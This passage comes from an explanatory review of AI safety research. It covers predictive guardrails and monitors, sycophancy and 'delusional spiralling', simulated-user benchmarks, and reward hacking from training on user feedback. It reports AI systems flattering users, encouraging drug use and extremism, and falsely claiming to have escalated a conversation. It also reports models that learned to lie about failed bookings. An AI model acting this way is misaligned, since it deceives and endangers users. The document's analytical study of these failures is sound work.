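In the second experiment, an agent reads a shop's web page as text and has to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout by removing at most five items. The test used only eight starting carts. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven (87.5%), while the untrained version of ReGuard's own model succeeded with five (62.5%). If training made no difference and the runs were independent, ReGuard would still beat the untrained model by at least this much about 28% of the time.

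A few lines of ordinary code could also solve the task without a predictive guardrail, by removing the five most expensive items. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's result suggests capable models may already be able to recover in situations that are common on the web.

The third experiment also involves driving, but here ReGuard can only advise the driver, which is a second language model. In one version, the driver obeys only warnings that sound urgent and otherwise does something different from what the adviser recommends. This driver reached the goal in 53.3% of runs with ReGuard as adviser, compared with 42.9% with the untrained model. When the driver was not set up to behave this way, it reached the goal in 84.9% of runs with ReGuard and 82.4% with the untrained model.

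ReGuard's prompt already included the correct manoeuvre, which the guardrail computed from the full state, and the information that the driver would listen only to urgent warnings. The experiment therefore tested whether ReGuard could learn persuasive wording from its effect on the car. It did to some extent, and began stressing the danger and writing its advice in capitals, but 46.5% of runs with the stubborn driver still failed. Real drivers might respond quite differently, for example by ignoring constant urgent warnings.

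Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard as an adviser that gave advice only when the driver's intended action looked dangerous. The advice raised the stubborn driver's success rate from 26.4% to 41.6%, though ReGuard intervened at 72.4% of the steps.

### Simulators, definitions and proof

The method needs a simulator that predicts outcomes reliably. Such a simulator is fairly easy to build for driving, where a program can compute the distance to an obstacle, and for shopping, where it can add up prices. It is much harder to build for most conversations. Nobody has a simulator that can predict whether a reply to a depressed user will leave them better off next week, and a guardrail trained on a bad simulator would learn to produce good outcomes only in that simulator. Pandya and colleagues call building a reliable simulator an open challenge for many kinds of agent.

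Each guardrail is also limited to the one definition of failure it learned. ReGuard's success at keeping shopping carts under $50 is no evidence that it could protect a user's privacy. An operator with a new safety requirement would have to retrain it, and training for the shopping task took 150 hours. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) pursues a more flexible design in which people describe in words what the filter should avoid.

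ReGuard also has no proof that it works, because the mathematics guarantees safety for the true value function and ReGuard has only a learned approximation. Pandya and colleagues suggest that engineers could add a statistical guarantee afterwards with conformal prediction, which uses fresh trials to set a threshold. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) combines conformal prediction with several learned filters.

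An engineer could apply this to ReGuard by collecting 99 new situations in which the fallback failed, looking up the monitor's score for each, and setting the threshold at the 95th smallest score. Another such situation from the same source would then have at most a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold and being missed. With a threshold of zero, ReGuard missed 44% of unsafe actions. The new threshold would cause more needless interventions, possibly many more. The guarantee would no longer hold if the situations changed, for example if somebody moved the obstacles.

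Operators therefore need a plan for when the guardrail fails. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, proposes giving an agent more autonomy only when each safety requirement has a measurable warning signal, an action decided in advance and a named person to take over.

### Replacing the simulator with a language model

When no simulator is available, a guardrail can ask a language model to predict what will happen. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate computers. In the paper's example, an agent gets a project running by changing the computer's main version of Python, which later breaks other programs that depend on the old version. SafePred asks a language model to predict the short-term and long-term effects of each proposed action and compares them with a list of safety rules. If it finds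 a serious risk, it explains the danger to the agent, which then revises its action and its plan.

On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which a GPT-4o agent followed the safety rules from 87% to 99%. A guardrail that considered only the current situation reached 93%. SafePred also raised task completion from 22% to 35%, so the agent did not become safer by doing less. The evidence that foresight made the difference is weak, because on tasks with delayed risks the agent already followed the rules in 41 of 44 tasks (93.2%) without a guardrail, compared with all 44 with SafePred.

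*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a broader test, which compared agents built on four models with and without predictions from a language model. When a guardrail blocked actions with bad predicted consequences, all four agents followed the safety rules more closely in office-style computer tasks. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose for one agent and fell for the other three. The guardrail also increased the number of tokens per task about sixfold in the computer tasks and threefold in the household ones.

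Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the predictions. With one agent, they gave the guardrail the opposite of what the language model had predicted. The agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1 out of 100, but its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. The agent presumably became safer by getting very little done, much as the one-step classifier avoided crashes by ending the simulation. An evaluator who looked only at safety scores would have preferred the guardrail with the inverted predictions.

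Several models became much worse at recognising risks more than one step ahead, which is where a predictive guardrail most needs accurate predictions. Their overall accuracy sometimes hardly changed, because most steps were harmless and easy to classify. These results do not apply directly to ReGuard, which learned from simulated outcomes and has its own fallback, but they suggest that prompting a language model to predict outcomes is not yet an adequate replacement for a simulator.

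There is also little direct evidence on whether recovery helps language-model agents outside driving. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), checking tool calls before execution significantly reduced the rate of unsafe calls from a baseline of 10.6%. Letting agents revise their plans brought no significant further benefit, but they attempted only 31 revisions in 1,600 trials, far too few to detect a modest effect.

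### Looking ahead within a text

If failure means producing certain words, the language model can serve as the simulator, since developers can run it and see what it writes. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) uses this approach to predict offensive language. At each token, a monitor reads the model's internal representation of the text and estimates how offensive the reply will become if the model continues unchanged. A classifier trained on tweets supplies the margin. If the monitor predicts an offensive reply, the method tries small random changes to the representation and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome.

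Across five open models, the more cautious version of the monitor raised the alarm an average of 7 to 12 tokens into an offensive reply. On Llama 2, it caught 98% of offensive replies but also flagged 25% of harmless ones. In one test collection, about 14% of Llama 2's replies were offensive. At those rates, 1,000 replies would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones.

For prompts that had led to offensive replies, steering made 54% to 85% of the replies inoffensive, depending on the model. Some of the steered replies made little sense, such as one that had been heading towards sexual violence but instead invited the reader to imagine being in the shoes of a snowstorm.

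This method predicts upcoming text but not its consequences in the world. It could not have prevented the accident with the metal bowl, because nothing in the advice to use a microwave is offensive. However, Karnik and Bansal tested it on actual language model output, whereas ReGuard has run only in simulators and SafePred only on benchmarks. None of the three has been tested with real users.

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) offers a framework that covers both kinds of guardrail. It describes a generative model as four nested loops. The innermost passes information between the tokens of a text, the next carries it through the model's layers, and the third builds an output step by step. The outermost is the model's interaction with users and the world. Karnik and Bansal intervene inside the model, where a controller can read and change the internal state directly. ReGuard works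 in the outermost loop, which Amo Alonso and Pavone consider the hardest to govern because a controller can only add inputs and observe outputs. Their article is a tutorial that draws on existing experiments with language models and a simulated robot, and they call the framework "far from being a finished theory".

For the outermost loop, they describe a way to estimate which outcomes a user could bring about. An evaluator sorts the possible outcomes into categories, runs many conversations with randomly chosen interventions, and records which categories appear. With ten categories, 104 conversations are enough to be 95% sure of seeing every category that has at least a 5% chance of appearing in each conversation. In one test, users could steer the small model Gemma3-4B to barely half of the range from informal to formal writing, even after five rounds of feedback. Like an ordinary safety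 test, the method would almost certainly miss a harmful outcome with a one-in-a-million chance.

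## How users and chatbots change each other during a conversation

A feedback loop can form within a single conversation, without any retraining. A chatbot's reply changes what a user believes or feels, and so changes what they write next. That message then becomes part of the text the model uses to generate its next reply.

*SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing medical triage chatbots, includes an exchange in which a simulated patient talks the chatbot out of correct advice. The patient describes a symptom, and the chatbot escalates the case as an emergency. The patient then plays the symptom down without adding any medical information, and the chatbot withdraws its advice. A grader who read only the first piece of advice would have missed the failure.

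### The human–AI game

Bajcsy and Fisac describe this kind of loop as a game with two players, a user and an AI system. Three things have a state at each step: the world (s), the AI system (z_AI) and the human (z_H). If a_AI and a_H are the actions of the system and the human, the states change as follows:

s′ = f_s(s, a_AI, a_H)

z_H′ = f_H(z_H, a_AI, a_H, o_H)

z_AI′ = f_AI(z_AI, a_AI, a_H, o_AI)

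A prime marks the state one step later, and o_H and o_AI are what each player observes of the outside world. The human's state consists of their beliefs and intentions. The human's actions include messages, a thumbs-up, and things they do elsewhere, such as buying something online.

In the triage example, s contains the patient's illness, z_H their fear of a hospital visit, and z_AI the chatbot's picture of the case. The patient's second message changes z_AI but not the illness, so the chatbot's picture becomes less accurate.

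Bajcsy and Fisac require a system to keep its user safe "for any conceivable human behavior". Their value function assumes a worst-case user, whom they call a virtual adversary, so a designer can plan for unusual users without estimating how common they are. A system designed around the average user could fail the same minority of users every time.

### How small changes add up

An invented example shows why an evaluator might need to follow the whole loop. A user thinks there is a 5% chance that they have made a major mathematical discovery. They describe it to a chatbot, which agrees that it looks important, and they treat the agreement as weak evidence. Specifically, they assume that the chatbot would be 1.2 times as likely to agree if the discovery were real (60% against 50%, say). By Bayes' rule, each agreeing reply multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio:

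odds after n replies = (0.05 / 0.95) × 1.2ⁿ

| Agreeing replies | User's credence in the discovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 15 | 45% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 30 | 93% |

No single reply raises the user's confidence in the discovery by more than 4.6 percentage points. A grader could read all 20 replies and find none of them alarming, even though the user ends up thinking the discovery is probably real.

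The arithmetic is correct, but the user has misjudged the evidence. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the discovery was real, its agreement is not evidence, and the user's credence should have stayed at 5%. The user has also counted one source 20 times, since all 20 replies came from the same model responding to the same description. Even if the first reply justified a likelihood ratio of 1.2, treating all 20 as a single opinion would have raised the user's credence only to 6%.

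### How much pessimism is appropriate

Suppose the chatbot in the example must keep the user's credence below 50%. The number of times it may agree then depends on the designer's assumption about how strongly users react to agreement.

| Assumed likelihood ratio | Agreeing replies allowed |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 0 |

At least one user would be convinced by a single encouraging remark. A chatbot that had to protect that user could never encourage anyone, even a mathematician with a real discovery. Control engineers have had the same problem, and Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that rigidly pessimistic assumptions about people have often made automated systems too cautious even in ordinary situations.

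Bajcsy and Fisac reply that the pessimism should be "appropriate". They let designers exclude reckless behaviour from the virtual adversary's options and vary those options with the conversation, so that a chatbot can allow for stronger reactions from a user who hasn't slept for three days than from a student checking homework. They suggest using a language model to generate possible human responses, but leave open how to decide which to include.

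A chatbot cannot always recognise who needs extra caution, though. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

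### A model of delusional spiralling

Chandra and colleagues call it "delusional spiraling" when long conversations with a chatbot leave someone highly confident of an outlandish belief. A common explanation is sycophancy, a bias towards agreeing with users and validating their opinions. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before releasing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to examine whether sycophancy could mislead even a perfectly rational user.

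In the model, a user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the claims, choosing it with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two new pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the true claim and a 40% chance of favouring the false one.
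3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot chose the piece at random and reported it honestly.

An impartial chatbot behaves exactly as the user assumes. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the claim the user has just made, inventing evidence if necessary. A "factual" sycophant also favors the user's claim but reports only true evidence. None of the three steers the user toward a fixed conclusion.

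The user starts undecided, and each report changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. To become 99% sure of the false claim, they must therefore hear 12 more reports for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often this happened. With these settings, the long-run probabilities can also be calculated directly:

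| Chatbot | Chance of supporting the false claim after the user voices it | Chance that the user ever becomes 99% sure of it |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 0.8% |
| Factual sycophant in half of its replies | 52% | 6% |
| Factual sycophant in every reply | 64% | 15% |
| Inventing sycophant in half of its replies | 70% | 31% |
| Inventing sycophant in every reply | 100% | 50% |

The rates within 100 rounds are lower where the drift is slow. The factual sycophant is the most instructive case because it never lies, so a fact-checker would pass every reply. When the user voices the false claim, the chance that at least one of two true pieces of evidence supports it is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. The user, who thinks the evidence arrives at random, moves towards the false claim, becomes more likely to voice it again and gets more support for it. This can happen even if the chatbot isn't sycophantic in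 every reply. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of leading models from 2025 that put the rate of sycophantic replies at 50% to 70%.

To isolate the effect of the feedback loop, they also simulated a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said. It misled some users, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot that made up evidence, whatever the rate of invention. Invented evidence therefore misleads more users when it follows their opinions.

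They next tried warning the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. This informed user works out from the chatbot's replies how far to trust it. The warning made spirals much rarer but did not eliminate them. An inventing sycophant still raised the rate of spirals significantly above the impartial chatbot's when 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic. Above that, the user noticed the pattern and stopped believing it. The factual sycophant was more dangerous to an informed user than the inventing one, probably because selected truths look more like ordinary evidence. So if a developer eliminated false statements but not sycophancy, the remaining sycophancy would be harder for users to detect.

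Within the model, this result is causal because only the chatbot's behaviour differed between the simulations. It is less clear how well the model describes real people, since its user has no friends, books or other sources of information and never gets bored and leaves. Chandra and colleagues argue that a rational user sets an upper limit on how well real people could resist, but a real person who can consult other sources may be safer than a rational user who can't.

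The results also depend heavily on the user's initial belief. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers all the rates without changing the pattern. Under their rules, however, the pattern does change for a user who initially gives the false claim about a 5% chance of being true. Such a user mostly voices the true claim, which the sycophant then supports. The inventing sycophant would eventually mislead about three such users in a million, compared with about 450 in a million for the impartial chatbot.

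The user with the mathematical discovery also started at 5% but ended at 67%, because they kept bringing up the exciting possibility and the chatbot kept agreeing with it. So how dangerous sycophancy is to someone who starts with a sensible view depends on what they choose to talk about. People probably raise thrilling or frightening ideas far more often than they believe them, which would make the model's estimate for such users too low.

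### The case of Allan Brooks

Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, describes Allan Brooks as a Canadian father who became convinced he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. His conversations with ChatGPT in May 2025 lasted nearly a month. Brooks later gave the transcripts, which total more than a million words, to Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher.

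According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet. It treated signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to contact the National Security Agency.

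OpenAI already had tools that could have detected some of this. It had developed classifiers with the MIT Media Lab to study users' emotional well-being and had released them publicly that March, without committing to use them. Adler later ran some of them on Brooks's conversations. In a sample of 200 messages, they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming the user's uniqueness, according to the news story *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*.

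Those percentages would be easier to interpret alongside figures for ordinary conversations. If the classifiers found unwavering agreement in 80% of messages in chats about recipes, 85% would be unremarkable. If the usual figure were 50%, 170 agreeing messages out of 200 would be very unusual. A developer could therefore detect some spirals by counting agreement over a whole conversation, even though a single agreeing message would be almost no evidence of one.

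The classifiers measure what ChatGPT wrote, not its effect on Brooks. The transcripts are better evidence of causation because they show specific claims and instructions from the chatbot. But they can't show what Brooks would have come to believe with a less agreeable chatbot, or with none.

Chandra and colleagues note that both Brooks and Torres kept spiralling even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic. They also cite several studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy trusted the chatbot less, while others accepted the sycophancy as valid or even liked it. One participant described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". A warning label would probably help the first group more than the second.

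ChatGPT kept misleading Brooks after he stopped believing the delusion. When he asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI, it said it had done so and that human reviewers would treat the matter as a serious incident. ChatGPT could not report conversations, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. A user who believes such a promise may stop looking for help. Brooks doubted it and wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he protested, they sent him general advice about errors and suggested giving bad replies a thumbs-down.

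Adler recommends giving chatbots an accurate list of their own features and testing whether they describe themselves honestly. This is much easier to test than sycophancy because a developer knows whether a feature, such as a reporting function, exists.

### Evidence about effects on people

Brooks and Torres are among almost 300 people whose cases the Human Line Project had documented by late 2025. Chandra and colleagues also cite reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Such a collection can establish that these harms happen and suggest how, but because it includes only people for whom things went wrong, it cannot show how many others had similar conversations without harm.

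Collections of chat logs are selective in the same way. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. This is direct evidence of bad replies. But people with delusions write delusional messages, and an agreeable model will echo them, so the logs would show a strong association between delusional messages and delusional replies even if the replies did not affect anyone's beliefs.

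Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 17 of the 28 cases (61%) that Bergson and colleagues found in medical records involved patients in a first episode of psychosis, and that such patients may be especially vulnerable to chatbots that validate distorted beliefs. That may be right, but if first-episode patients tend to be younger and use chatbots more, they would be overrepresented even if a given conversation was no more dangerous for them than for other patients. To test whether they are more vulnerable, an investigator would need to compare them with other patients who had used chatbots just as much.

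Researchers can avoid these problems by running an experiment in which they assign each person to a chatbot. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Each version took either the participant's political side or the other side, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. If researchers assign the versions at random, the groups should be alike at the start, so a later difference in their attitudes is evidence that the chatbot influenced them.

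The result in the paper's title complicates the simple account of sycophancy. A political ally who disagrees and an opponent who agrees both defy expectations, so the effect of agreement may depend on whom it seems to come from. It would be rash to extend this to Brooks, though, because a politics experiment can't reproduce a month of obsessive conversation about saving the world, and researchers couldn't ethically assign people to a chatbot to try to induce delusions in half of them.

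In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues therefore propose measuring smaller changes in people soon after a conversation. They argue that transcripts alone are not enough because two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind. An evaluator could ask people how certain they now are of a belief, how open they are to evidence against it and how strongly they want to continue the conversation, then track their sleep and behaviour. In the invented example, the evaluator would ask the user for their credence after replies 5, 10 and 15, when it is still well short of conviction.

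### Tests with simulated users

Developers can't expose people to a possibly dangerous model just to test it, so many multi-turn tests, like Transluce's, use another language model to play the user. It receives a description of a character and a situation, reads each reply from the chatbot under test and writes the next message. Unlike a fixed script, a simulated user can react to what the chatbot says, so the test includes a version of the influence that users and chatbots have on each other.

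The Christchurch Call Foundation applied this approach to violent extremism in its Elevate benchmark, which tested 11 chatbots. The foundation supports commitments that governments and technology companies made after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed the foundation's adviser Mackenzie Rice about the benchmark in November 2026. Rice said that earlier safety work had focused on practical help for attackers, such as planning and weapons. Elevate covers an earlier stage, when someone's motivation to cause harm is still developing.

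In some of its scenarios, a user looks for information, and the chatbot has to recognise the risk and refuse or give only part of an answer. In others, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid escalating it ideologically. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, explain that the team based the opening messages on open-source intelligence research. A panel checked the scenarios, and its members include practitioners who work with people leaving violent extremism. Experts helped write the scoring rubric, and the team planned to compare the verdicts of AI and human judges.

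A chatbot fails a conversation if most judges fail it. Rice defends this rule by arguing that people disagree about what counts as harm when a user is only venting. Majority voting produces a usable verdict, but it hides how close the vote was. The chatbot would pass even if 49% of a large panel thought that a reply would push somebody towards violence.

*Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, assessed both general-purpose chatbots and companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes some of the conversations. In one, about crime by migrants, Gab.ai's chatbot Arya recommended after several exchanges buying guns and forming "a patrol group of trusted White men". In another, about harm that feminism supposedly does to men, the companion chatbot Nomi gradually gave way and after ten exchanges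 said it would no longer defend feminism. A test of only three exchanges might have recorded Nomi as resisting.

Results like these depend on how the tester instructs the simulated user. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots reinforce parasocial behaviour, in which a user treats the chatbot as a person they have a relationship with. Its simulated users must keep escalating when the chatbot objects. Before sending a message, they must check whether an observer would think they had backed off, and rewrite it if so. Most conversations can end only once the chatbot has repeatedly refused or has given in for good, or once they reach a maximum length.

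These users resemble Bajcsy and Fisac's virtual adversary. Tests with them, like other adversarial tests, can reveal weaknesses but not how common they are in real use, because many real users drop a subject after one discouraging reply. SIM-UT's simulated patients were freer to stop, and mostly did so when they were satisfied and had no more questions. That is more natural, but a patient whom the chatbot has wrongly reassured may end the test early.

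*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, used simulated users on a much larger scale, with 48,540 conversations across ten models. The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful, so comparing models only on helpfulness would miss most of the difference between them.

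The automated judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, was 0.667:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.667

The judge achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over chance. This check measures only how accurately the judge scores transcripts, so even a perfect result would not show that a real person would have written the user's half.

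There is much less evidence on how well simulated users match real ones. Expert review, as in Elevate, can reject scenarios that seem unrealistic. But a message can be realistic in isolation and still be an unlikely response to the chatbot's last reply, and the loop depends on those responses. A stricter check would give the simulator the first part of a real conversation, have it write the user's next message many times, and compare how often the simulated user backs down, escalates or leaves with how often real users did at similar points.

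SIM-UT's conversations were also much shorter than Brooks's. They had at most ten turns, or 4,000 words at 400 words per exchange, and Brooks's transcripts were about 250 times as long. In the invented example, the user's credence was only 25% after the chatbot had agreed ten times. Testers could run longer conversations fairly cheaply, but they would also have to make the simulated user's beliefs change at a realistic rate, and they don't know what that rate is.

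Simulated users are more reliable when the question concerns only the chatbot. Before recruiting participants for the partisan experiment, researchers ran 64 simulated conversations per topic, half with deliberately toxic user messages, to check that the chatbot kept to its assigned role and did not become toxic in return. They then used human participants to find out how the conversations affected people's attitudes.

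## Training on user feedback

Users and a chatbot keep influencing each other after a conversation ends if the developer trains the next model on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or an emoji. The new model answers differently, so users ask it different things and approve of different answers, and their new ratings shape the version after that. Each cycle of this slower feedback loop takes weeks or months.

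In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe such a loop at Meta, which offers chatbots with invented personalities on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built 15 versions of the underlying model between January 2024 and April 2025. For each new version, they collected conversations with the current one, paid annotators to rank alternative replies, trained on the results and tested the new model on a random share of users for a week. They aimed to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the chatbots. Seven of the eight versions they released to the public increased engagement.

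### How a heart becomes a reward

Users rate only a tiny fraction of replies, so developers first train a separate reward model to predict how users would react to any reply. The chatbot then writes several replies to each of many queries, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's AI assistant using the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Users gave a heart to about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight predicted hearts had alongside helpfulness and safety, then gave each version to a random group of users.

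| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

The assistant began saying goodbye because people often leave a heart at the end of a friendly chat. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The reward model learned this association, and in some conversations the most heavily trained version of the assistant said goodbye in every reply. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats sycophancy as another case of reward hacking. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model scores agreement highly, and the chatbot learns to agree.

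The 28% increase was also small in absolute terms, from 1 heart per 1,000 messages to 1.28, so nearly all messages got no heart from either version. A small and probably unusual set of reactions changed how the assistant spoke to all users.

### A stable model can be a bad one

A developer whose model changes its users might try to keep up with those changes by retraining on fresh data. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research that followed, describes the effect as a distribution shift caused by deploying the model.

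Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that arise when people use that model, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of how badly it does on one item of data, Z. Its performative risk is its average loss on the data it gives rise to:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its deployment produces gives back the same model.

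Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the real chance. A forecaster who starts at 50% sees 60% heads and raises the forecast to 60%. The real chance then rises to 63%, and with repeated updates both settle at 64.3%. That forecast is stable and accurate. But a forecast of 75% has a lower average squared error, even though the real chance is then only 67.5%. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

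"Optimal" here means best by the developer's own measure. If that measure is user approval, the optimal chatbot may be one that makes its users easier to please.

Stability is even less reassuring. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that retraining can lead to the worst model available. In a simple case of their example, a model with setting θ between 0 and 1 produces data z = 0.75θ and earns a score of 100 × (θz − θ²/2). For any fixed z, the score is highest at θ = z, so retraining chooses that setting.

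| Current setting | Score in use | Setting after retraining | Score of the retrained model on current data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.75 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 14 | 0.56 | 16 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 0.42 | 9 |

Each retrained model beats its predecessor on the data the developer has but does worse after release, because releasing it changes the data. Retraining ends at a setting of 0, where the score is also 0, the lowest possible, yet the developer sees nothing wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) points out that the data a stable model induces cannot show that the model is suboptimal.

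Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining converges to a stable model that is close to an optimal one if the data depend only weakly on the model and the loss has a suitable mathematical shape. It would be optimistic to assume that a chatbot meets these conditions. Their framework also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever it is deployed, but someone who has been flattered for a year may react to a frank reply differently from a new user.

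Some evidence suggests that the data change over time. Nie and colleagues found that a reward model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in that month's batch but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The chatbots' influence on users may be one reason for the drop, but Meta was also adding features and the mix of conversations was changing, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

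### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A public example of this loop is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that all the changes together "may have played a part" by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably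 amplified the shift.

An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose a candid reply scores 80 for quality and 50 for approval, while a flattering one scores 60 and 90. If approval makes up a share w of the total reward and quality makes up the rest, the flattering reply earns more when 40w > 20(1 − w), that is, when w is more than one third. If three changes each add 15 percentage points to approval's share, starting from zero, each would pass a test on its own, but together they raise the share to 45%, and the model learns to flatter.

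OpenAI had several chances to notice the update's sycophancy before release. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of queries, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares a random group of users given the new model with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers who tried the model said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody formally flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

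The A/B test was weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to get good ratings. A favourable result was therefore likely whether or not the replies had become more useful.

OpenAI had begun the release on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

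In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities. In its second, it promised to add tests for sycophancy, run trials with volunteers before some releases, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle changes. Most importantly, it committed to blocking a release over a model's behaviour even when the A/B test looks good, so that users' approval would no longer decide the matter. A choice of personalities might still let approval decide how the model behaves for users who would choose a flattering one.

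### Experiments with gameable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown in simulation that training on approval could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* studied gameable feedback, which is approval that a model can win by harmful means. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, and other language models rated its replies as those users would. The researchers then trained it to produce more replies like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated. They repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

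| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | support for a harmful urge, such as drug use or theft | to encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | not hearing about an error they couldn't see | to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky act | a pleasant short-term result after doing it | to leave out the dangers |
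| Politics | agreement | to agree strongly, however extreme the view |

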